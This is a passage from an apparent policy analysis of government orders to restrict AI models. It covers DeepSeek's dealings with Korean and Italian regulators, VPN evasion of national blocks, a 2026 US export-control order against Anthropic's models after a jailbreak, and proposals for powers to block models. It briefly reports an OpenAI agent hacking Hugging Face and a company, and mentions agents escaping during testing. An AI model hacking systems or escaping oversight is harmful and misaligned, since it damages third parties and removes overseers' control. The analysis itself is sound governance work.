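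The PIPC thought DeepSeek would need considerable time to fix this, so it recommended a pause. DeepSeek agreed, and its app came off the Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. BusinessWorld reported that the company had appointed legal representatives in South Korea the week before, and that its website stayed open. At that point, Italians could also use the website but not download the app.

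DeepSeek changed its Korean service over the next ten weeks. On 17 March it began letting users opt out of having their prompts used for AI training. It submitted a Korean privacy policy on 28 March, and on 10 April it stopped sending users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate. It also added age checks and fixed several security weaknesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

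The PIPC published its findings on 24 April and recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano. If a company accepts such a recommendation within ten days, Korean law treats it as a formal order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April.

Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, whereas The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that it accepted them only in part. The company had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the PIPC planned further inspections.

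Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. But the finding it cites came from the final round of a government competition for good administration, which is weak evidence that anyone retested the app. Stopping the flow of prompts to Volcano did reduce the hazard, if the change lasted. The age checks could be anything from a serious barrier to a tick box that children can easily get past.

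### Why the two countries got different results

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference, starting with the PIPC's reputation. The PIPC had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving Kakao Pay, a Korean payments company. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the PIPC imposed record fines on Google and Meta in 2022 and fined Meta another 21.6 billion won in November 2024. But unlike DeepSeek, all three companies had operations in South Korea, so the PIPC would probably have found it just as hard as the Garante to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

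South Korea strengthened its rules about local representatives in April 2025, two months after DeepSeek had appointed representatives and paused its app. The stricter rules, which they suggest as the next explanation, therefore can't be why the company cooperated in February.

Christakis and Raj mainly emphasize the possibility that South Korea was commercially more important to DeepSeek than any single European country. That may be true, but they give no sales figures for South Korea or Italy. DeepSeek had about 1.5 million users in South Korea, according to Radio Free Asia, but the app was free there too. South Korea also has fewer people than Italy, about 52 million compared with about 59 million.

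Timing and the regulators' approach probably mattered as well. In late January DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, and it was coping with sudden worldwide fame and cyberattacks that disrupted new registrations. By mid-February it had had time to find lawyers, and on 14 February it published privacy terms for European users as well. The PIPC also told DeepSeek from the start of the pause that the app could return once it met Korean law. The Garante imposed a ban two days after its first letter, although it had little to negotiate about with a company that denied being subject to the law.

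### Cheap and expensive demands

DeepSeek's later dealings with the AGCM show that it was willing to cooperate with an Italian authority. The AGCM opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot invents facts. DeepSeek did not reply to the first notice, according to its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the commitments it later filed through a Milan law firm. By September, its representatives were attending a hearing.

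In December the AGCM made DeepSeek's promises binding and closed the case without finding a violation. DeepSeek had 90 days to add permanent warnings in Italian, translate its terms of use and work on reducing invented answers. It faces a fine of up to €10 million if it does not comply. The AGCM thought the warnings and translations would have been enough by themselves. They are also by far the easiest to check, because DeepSeek set no target for how often its chatbot may invent things.

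On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials asked DeepSeek's chatbot how it was and got a reply in Italian, even though the Garante's ban on processing Italians' data was still in force. At the time, the AGCM was about to approve improvements to the same service for Italian users.

In both proceedings, DeepSeek had the same Italian market at stake and no office in Italy, but the demands were very different. One called for a warning in Italian, which takes almost no work to add. In the other, the Garante objected, among other things, to storing data in China, where DeepSeek has all its offices.

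Two other European cases fit the same pattern. In May 2025 the Greek data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and within a week DeepSeek had hired a Vienna firm that provides this service. The same month, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek either to remove its apps from the German stores, to stop sending data to China, or to meet the legal requirements for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. One of Berlin's main objections was the power Chinese authorities have over data held by Chinese companies, which DeepSeek could not have changed even by spending heavily on extra protection.

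Berlin's data protection authority then reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June, but both companies left it in their stores. Christakis and Raj doubt the authority's legal argument, because EU guidance says the rules on data transfers do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users. They think other parts of EU privacy law still apply to DeepSeek.

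The cost of compliance does not fully explain which changes companies make. DeepSeek let Koreans opt out of having their prompts used for training, but by January 2026 it still had not offered Europeans the same option, although extending it would presumably have been cheap. It seems to have made only the changes that a particular regulator was pressing for.

### How well does market value predict withdrawal?

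| Case | Value of the market | Cost of the demand | Local presence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta in Brazil | About 102 million Facebook users | Low: notices, a simpler form, no data from minors | Subsidiary | Back in under three months; a delay and probably a bargaining move |
| Meta AI in the EU | Europe is nearly a quarter of revenue | Fairly low: notices, a better form, changes to the data | European headquarters | Back after nine months; a delay and partly a bargaining move |
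| DeepSeek and Italy's privacy regulator | Free service, no advertising | High if data must leave China | None | App withdrawn, website left open; ban in force a year later |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | About 1.5 million users of a free service | Moderate: new data handling, age checks, security fixes | Legal representatives from February 2025 | Back after ten weeks; a delay |
| DeepSeek and Italy's competition authority | Free service, no advertising | Low: warnings and translations | None, but Italian lawyers | Stayed and promised changes |
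| DeepSeek in Germany | Free service | High if data must leave China | None | Stayed without complying |

The prediction fits Meta, which had valuable markets and could satisfy the regulators cheaply. It also fits the end of Cruise's robotaxi business, which was losing money.

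## Can a national order keep people from a model?

Blocking a model in a country does not always stop people there from using it. Some Italians got around OpenAI's block in 2023, and people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still reach Grok during the blocks of January 2026. Outsiders can't see who uses these services, so nobody has published a reliable count of the people who got through. Researchers have looked for indirect signs in web searches, programmers' public work and the wording of scientific papers.

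### Italy's block in 2023

People often get round a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their internet traffic through another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Google searches about VPNs in Italy during the block with an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what they would have been without it. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, search interest was 52 points above the estimate on a 100-point scale. Over the week it averaged 21 points above.

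The scale is relative, so it doesn't give the number of searches, and people who search for a VPN may not use one. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Italian use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. VPN searches returned to normal within days, perhaps because people had found a VPN or had given up.

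The same researchers measured how the block affected programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) expanded this work and replaced the earlier paper. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same block over a longer period. All of these studies compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that happened in all the countries.

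| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the block began | Five working days | Four working days | Four weeks, plus four weeks after access returned |
| Overall output | Software releases down about 50% for two days in one group; broader measures unchanged | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
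| Less experienced users | No clear difference | Slightly more active | Down 15.2% |

The 50% fall in the 2023 paper is less dramatic than it sounds because it covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a normal day. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of output in two groups of users, and this was the only one of the eight results that was statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

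In the 2024 paper, people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more productive without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to do some work on the site in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. More experienced users resolved fewer bug reports and similar tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had given beginners faulty code that they couldn't correct. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted people.

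Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Output fell most among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and it had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Users with moderate experience took up 15.2% fewer new programming languages during the block.

The longer period doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues got a similar overall result from the first week alone. The two teams also measured output differently. The 2024 paper recorded whether a person did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much work each person did. A beginner could be active on more days and still produce less. The block probably reduced Italian programmers' output, but the amount is uncertain.

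The block's effect on developers' output is harder to estimate because some people bypassed it. Bonabi and colleagues assume that few developers used VPNs in the first week, but Italian interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. If half of the developers kept their access and worked as before, an average fall of 6.4% means that the other half lost 12.8% of their output. People at work may have lost more output than people at home, because many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

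All of this concerns an early chatbot that programmers had used for only four months. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that by the end of 2024 AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions (self-contained pieces of code) that American programmers contributed to GitHub. A similar block in 2026 would probably disrupt programmers' work much more.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

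OpenAI does not allow people in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries to use ChatGPT. Early users needed a phone number and an IP address from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy tested whether these limits kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

Bao and colleagues took summaries of scientific papers written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT polish them. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", more often than scientists did, and others less often. They ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

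By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where OpenAI allowed it. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival, detected use did not differ significantly between restricted and permitted countries. Over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the study provides little evidence about Russia or Iran.

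The result does not show that a ban increases chatbot use. Demand may be higher in China because scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help with their English. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher in the restricted ones, but Chinese scientists may differ from South Korean ones in other ways.

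The method could also miss a lot of use in permitted countries. An American scientist who used ChatGPT to analyse data, but not to write the summary, would go undetected. The researchers' instructions to ChatGPT may have been more like the ones Chinese scientists gave it than the ones other scientists did. Some of the text could have come from another chatbot, although the gap appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, China's first major legal chatbot, opened to the public.

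Programming data, by contrast, suggest that restrictions may reduce use. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2024 AI wrote 11.7% of Python functions from China and 15.4% from Russia, compared with 24.3% from Germany. They suggest that sanctions may limit companies' use of AI for coding more than individuals' use. Their data come from GitHub, which may misrepresent China because many programmers there use a domestic alternative. If both studies are right, restrictions may affect people who need a model all day more than people who want a paragraph corrected.

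### Grok during the 2026 blocks

People in Indonesia and Malaysia could still use Grok while both countries were blocking it, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026). The governments used a simple network block that a VPN could bypass. Grok's account on X told a user that Malaysia's block was "pretty lightweight". eWeek also mentions reports that Indonesia had blocked only the app and left the website open.

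eWeek concludes that the blocks had little effect on Grok's availability, but it gives no figures for how many people used Grok before and during them. Even a weak block can put off people who would use a tool only if it is easy to reach. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that restrictions can discourage casual users without stopping determined ones.

The benefit then depends on how much of the harm comes from casual users. Suppose 900 casual users each make one abusive image and 100 determined users each make ten. A block that stops all the casual users but none of the determined ones cuts the number of users by 90%, but cuts the number of images by only 47%, from 1,900 to 1,000. Abuse on X was also concentrated among a few people, with nine accounting for about a fifth of the confirmed cases in the Delft study of Grok.

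A national block also can't protect people from users abroad. Someone in another country could still have used Grok to undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph and published the result. Preventing that required a change to Grok itself.

Evasion was less of a problem for Italy's order against ChatGPT, which was mainly about personal data. An Italian who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT mostly put their own data at risk. But a single skilled attacker who gets around a block on a dangerous hacking model could harm thousands of people.

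### Where an order can act

Governments can target the user's network, the businesses that distribute or host a model, or the company that makes it. A network block requires power only over local internet providers, so Indonesia and Malaysia could impose one without xAI's agreement. But the model keeps running abroad, and anyone who can disguise their location can still reach it.

Removing an app from Apple's and Google's stores mainly stops new downloads. DeepSeek's website stayed open in Italy and South Korea after its app disappeared from the stores there. Apple and Google may also refuse to remove an app, as they did when Berlin's regulator reported DeepSeek's.

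A government could put more pressure on a cloud provider, which rents out the computers that many AI models run on. If a provider stops hosting a model, the developer has to find another host or use its own machines. But a government can force a provider to stop only if it has power over that provider, and shutting down the model could cut off customers in many other countries.

An order to the developer of a closed model can cut off every user, because users never receive a copy of the model. They send requests to computers that the developer controls or rents. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, users could not regain access through a VPN because the model was not available in any country.

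A national order can keep people from a model only if the developer closes it everywhere. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT only for users who appeared to be in Italy, so they could get around the block with a VPN. Identity checks would be harder to evade, but users would have to hand over documents, which would create a new privacy risk.

The government also needs a way to make the company obey. The United States could threaten Anthropic with criminal penalties because the company's headquarters, staff and main business are there. Italy had little power over DeepSeek. A government without such power over a foreign developer can usually close a model only within its own borders, and some people there will get around the restriction. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, may be able to close a model to the whole world.

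### Where users go instead

Even a complete shutdown removes only one model, and its users may move to another, though programmers in Italy seem to have had few alternatives in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible there, but Bonabi and colleagues report that no rival general chatbot was available. Bonabi and colleagues are probably right about Claude, since they cite a news report that Anthropic launched it in Europe only in May 2024.

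Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that the order did not affect. If they had, output should have fallen less on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% on those projects and 8.5% on the others. The researchers treat these results as similar and see no evidence of substantial switching. The difference could be due to chance, but switching would produce a difference in the same direction, so some developers may have switched.

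Over several years, restrictions on foreign models can help create domestic substitutes. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of Chinese university students, says limits on foreign chatbots led China to develop its own more quickly. That suited the Chinese government, but a country that blocks a foreign model for safety reasons could end up with a domestic one that is no safer.

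Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine how it behaves), people can copy them to their own computers, and neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy. Users can also run the model without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A government can still order local companies to stop hosting the model, which would make it less convenient to use, especially if it is large enough to need expensive computers.

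In December 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by only about three months, though the gap may differ for particular skills such as hacking.

Switching to an open-weight copy can sometimes remove the danger that worried the regulator. The Garante objected partly to users' data being sent to China, but DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian with a powerful enough computer can run one at home without sending any data there. Running a model at home makes the danger of hacking worse, though, because no company can monitor what the user does.

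### Orders against a capability that several models share

If only one model has a dangerous ability, closing it can work until another model catches up. If open-weight models stay about three months behind, permanently closing the best public model would gain about three months before anyone could download an equally capable one. Defenders could use that time to fix important software, especially if they kept access to the closed model. One American official gave a similar reason for the June order.

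A rival's closed model may arrive much sooner. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, which officials thought had "Mythos-like" abilities. If the government had restricted only Anthropic, people who wanted those abilities could soon have bought them from OpenAI. Asking OpenAI to limit its launch too made more sense for controlling the capability, although the limits lasted only 13 days.

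Closing one model achieves very little if other available models have the same ability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggested that this was true of the flaws described in Amazon's report. If the jailbreak unlocked nothing beyond those flaws, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have moved to another model, including a Chinese one that the American government had no direct way to switch off. The order makes more sense if the jailbreak unlocked more.

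To keep people from a capability that several models share, an order has to cover every model that has it, including models that companies are about to release. For an open-weight model, a government has to act before the developer publishes the weights, and it may have no power to stop a developer in another country.

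## Which powers and procedures would make intervention credible?

The United States had the power to shut down Fable 5, but Anthropic and its customers did not know exactly what had prompted the order or what would end it. To be credible, an intervention must meet four conditions: the government can act before most of the harm happens, its order reaches the hazard, the company believes officials will use the power, and the company believes they will stop once it complies. A network block is a poor way to reach the hazard when the model runs abroad.

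A small extension of the earlier model shows why being able to avoid an order by complying matters as much as the threat of one. Suppose complying with a government request costs a company C, and an order would cost it L. Officials impose the order with probability p if the company refuses and with probability a even if it complies. The company's expected cost is pL if it refuses and C + aL if it complies, so it complies when C is less than (p − a)L.

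With C = 10, L = 40, p = 0.6 and a = 0.1, the threat is worth 20 and the company complies. If disagreement among officials about what they want raises a to 0.4, the threat is worth only 8 and the company refuses. The government could restore the threat to 20 by raising p to 0.9, but a believable promise to lift the order would do the same and take far fewer resources. In June 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts of whether a patch would end the order.

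### What governments can already do

| Power | Speed | Evidence required | Reasons | Review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | Same day | No published standard | Private | No other agency has to agree | Commerce decides |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Untested | Documents or the Commission's own evaluation | Given to the company | EU courts | Company can offer binding commitments |
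| Emergency data-protection order | Same day | Press reports can be enough | Published | Full panel, then courts | Published conditions, in ChatGPT's case |
| UK Online Safety Act | Nine months without a finding on X | A breach, or a likely breach with serious risk | Published | Company replies first; a court must approve any block | Company complies |
| California and New York frontier laws | No power to stop a model | Company's own reports | Company publishes summaries | Courts decide on fines | Not applicable |

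The "is informed" letter is the fastest of these powers and has the least developed procedure for lifting the restrictions it imposes. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve these letters. A company that applies for a licence after receiving a letter therefore faces a slower process than the one that created the requirement. Anthropic restored access to its models through negotiation and further decisions by the Commerce Department.

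Companies believe that Commerce will use this power again. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Act also lets the Commission demand safety measures when its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

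So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December it had announced no restriction or recall.

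The Commission may struggle to act in time. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can't stop an incident early if it hears about it at the same time as the public. It has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help.

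Data-protection regulators can act much faster, and the Garante publicly set out the conditions OpenAI had to meet for ChatGPT. But these regulators can use their powers only when there is a problem with personal data. A model can help someone hack a power station without mishandling anyone's data, so an emergency data-protection order would be an awkward way to deal with that danger.

The Online Safety Act lets a court restrict a service before Ofcom has proved a breach if the risk is too serious to wait. But Ofcom's powers over the social network X do not extend to the standalone Grok service, so a court could have cut off X without affecting the tool that caused most of the remaining problems.

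California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and the results of their tests, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. Companies must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens the limit to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. Neither law lets an official order a model offline, but a government with that power could use the reports to decide when to exercise it. Both laws apply equally to every company above their thresholds.

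### The legal dispute over the June letter

Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received it. One provision Commerce cited, section 744.22 of its export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls citing this section odd, because the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A Canadian accountant, for example, needed a licence. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

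Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind its regulations. The section allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, a description that fits a new AI model better. But the section still concerns exports, so Commerce would have to show that using a model counts as an export.

The letter's ban on foreign users inside the United States depends on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Anthropic's customers never receive the model itself. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't readily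 understand.

Commerce's best reply probably concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because a lab can automate distillation, but that danger would justify limits on mass questioning more easily than a ban on a foreign student asking one question.

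In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein treats this as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote use. This is not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that an agency already has.

A model's weights fit the export rules best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to fix the problem. The part of the order with the strongest legal basis was therefore the least useful against a jailbreak. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat particular answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, as controlled technology. Commerce would then have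 to specify which answers it meant, and the letter did not mention any.

Anthropic also had a possible defence in section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software from the export regulations. Foreign customers' use of Fable 5 was an export only if letting people use the model counts as releasing it, and in that case Anthropic had arguably released it to the whole public three days before the letter. Commerce could answer that Fable 5's users never received software they could pass on. The exemption would help much less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

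Other laws do not fit much better. Commerce could have put model weights on its published control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports the company's argument that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Commerce lifted the last restrictions a week after the company sued, so it had little left to gain from the case.

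Kessler defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards, so even a published summary of CAISI's findings would have helped settle which account was right. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

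Commerce's legal case for restricting people who only typed questions into Fable 5 looks weak. The order still worked in June because Anthropic complied within hours. A weak legal basis matters more in a longer dispute, because a company that expects to win in court has less reason to make an expensive repair, and a government that loses could lack the power to intervene when a more dangerous model appears.

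### Secrecy and speed against published reasons

Officials have good reasons to keep some information secret. Attackers could use a public description of a working jailbreak before the company has a fix. The evidence may come from spies or from a company that would stop reporting if officials named it. Advance notice of a closure could prompt a hostile government to use the model as heavily as possible while it still can.

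Commerce could keep the method secret, including the prompts, and still explain its intervention. Just Security argued that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the type of threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might have the same weakness. Commerce normally uses private letters to stop sales to particular buyers, where naming the buyer might spoil an investigation. But hundreds of millions of people knew within hours that Fable 5 was gone, so secrecy mostly hid the reasons from the people who had lost access.

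Published reasons also make an order useful to other companies. The paper mills reduced their discharges after a neighbour's fine because they knew what the fine was for. OpenAI could not tell which safeguard would have spared Anthropic the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check whether foreign staff could reach the models through internal tools or automated agents, which is a lot of work for companies that had no part in the jailbreak.

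A government that can act narrowly can act sooner and on weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reported jailbreak has a 10% chance of being serious, and that a serious one causes 50 units of harm a day. Waiting a day to check the report then causes 5 units of expected harm. If closing the model would cause its users 8 units of harm a day, officials should check first. But if they can prevent 80% of the jailbreak's harm by switching off one function, and this causes users only 1 unit of harm a day, they should do it immediately, because it prevents 4 units of expected harm a day.

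### A permit that California could narrow

A government can restrict part of a service, as California did in November 2026. Waymo's robotaxis operate under state permits, and on 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways. The restriction covered Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

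The department imposed the restriction because three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that repeated incursions into construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action.

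Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise also stopped its driverless service nationwide after California's 2023 suspension, but that order had halted all its driverless service in the state. Waymo kept most of its business, which gives it money and a reason to fix the fault.

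The case gives less reason to trust repairs. After Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May, the department imposed restrictions and corrective actions, but the same hazard returned within six months. Either the earlier fix was incomplete or nobody had tested it under enough conditions, so a regulator would have been wrong to accept it without checking it.

A permit for a frontier model could list its functions and groups of users separately, so that officials could suspend one without closing the rest. Functions are harder to separate in an AI model than freeways are from city streets, because a model uses many of the same skills to repair software and to attack it. But labs already divide their services in ways a regulator could use. Anthropic passes some security questions to a weaker model, and OpenAI gives verified defenders more help than it gives the public.

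### Proposals for new powers

In June, days before it became the target of such a power, Anthropic proposed a framework that would let the government block dangerous models. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Independent evaluators would review the companies' tests. The government could block or deter a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to worldwide revenue.

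OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let its evaluator block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as a sharp difference between the two companies. It also warns that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs, including thresholds and qualified assessors, does not exist yet. Anthropic's scheme would need much the same institutions, and mistakes by its assessors would have more serious consequences because those assessors could stop a product.

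In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could block training and internal use as well as public releases, subject to a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The law would also cover agents that escape during testing.

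David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). For example, a $5 million assessment would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.01% for a company with $50 billion.

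Sacks had made a related objection in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because a fixed threshold stops singling out the strongest models as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's June framework largely avoids this problem by covering only developers that also have high revenue or research spending. Lawmakers could add that second test to the draft bill if it lacks one.

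However, small companies can be exempt only if their models are not dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch those, but each model would have to be tested to know whether it qualifies. Giving every strong model a cheap screening test, and a full assessment only if it fails, would reduce the burden on start-ups while still checking their models.

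Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives without opposing regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit the leading company. But Anthropic had also just lost its best models to an order of the kind it wants to make lawful, and the government would hold the blocking power. The risk of regulatory capture is greatest in details such as who licenses and pays the evaluators.

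In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project criticises the plan from the other side. He supports the blocking power but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He also doubts that a good procedure can prevent contested decisions, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on tests, but a weaker reason to do without them, since officials would then make the same decisions with less evidence.

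Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Liability would give a lab a reason to fix dangers that officials have missed. But different state rules would raise the fixed costs that worry Sacks, though duplicating transparency rules costs less than duplicating powers to stop a model.

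Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million, which a leading lab might accept as a business expense. Anthropic's proposal to tie fines to revenue would deter large companies better.

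The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July after an OpenAI agent hacked a company, would let the federal cybersecurity agency order labs to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argued that the problem would not be that simple to fix. Critics argue that a required switch creates a security risk, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down services that hospitals or banks use. The June case suggests that labs can already take a public model offline within hours. A switch would be most useful when an agent has escaped onto other people's computers, but it might not work in that situation.

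### A worked design for an order

Suppose a lab has been selling a frontier model, H, for a week when a security company reports a jailbreak that makes H find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs water pumps. The numbers that follow are invented, but each step is based on something that went wrong or right in an actual case.

A written report triggers the process, and the government's testers have 24 hours to reproduce the result. That limit is realistic, since Britain's AI Security Institute has often found jailbreaks within hours. The testers send the report to the lab at once so it can begin work on a fix. Anthropic says that in June it got only verbal evidence and 90 minutes to withdraw its models.

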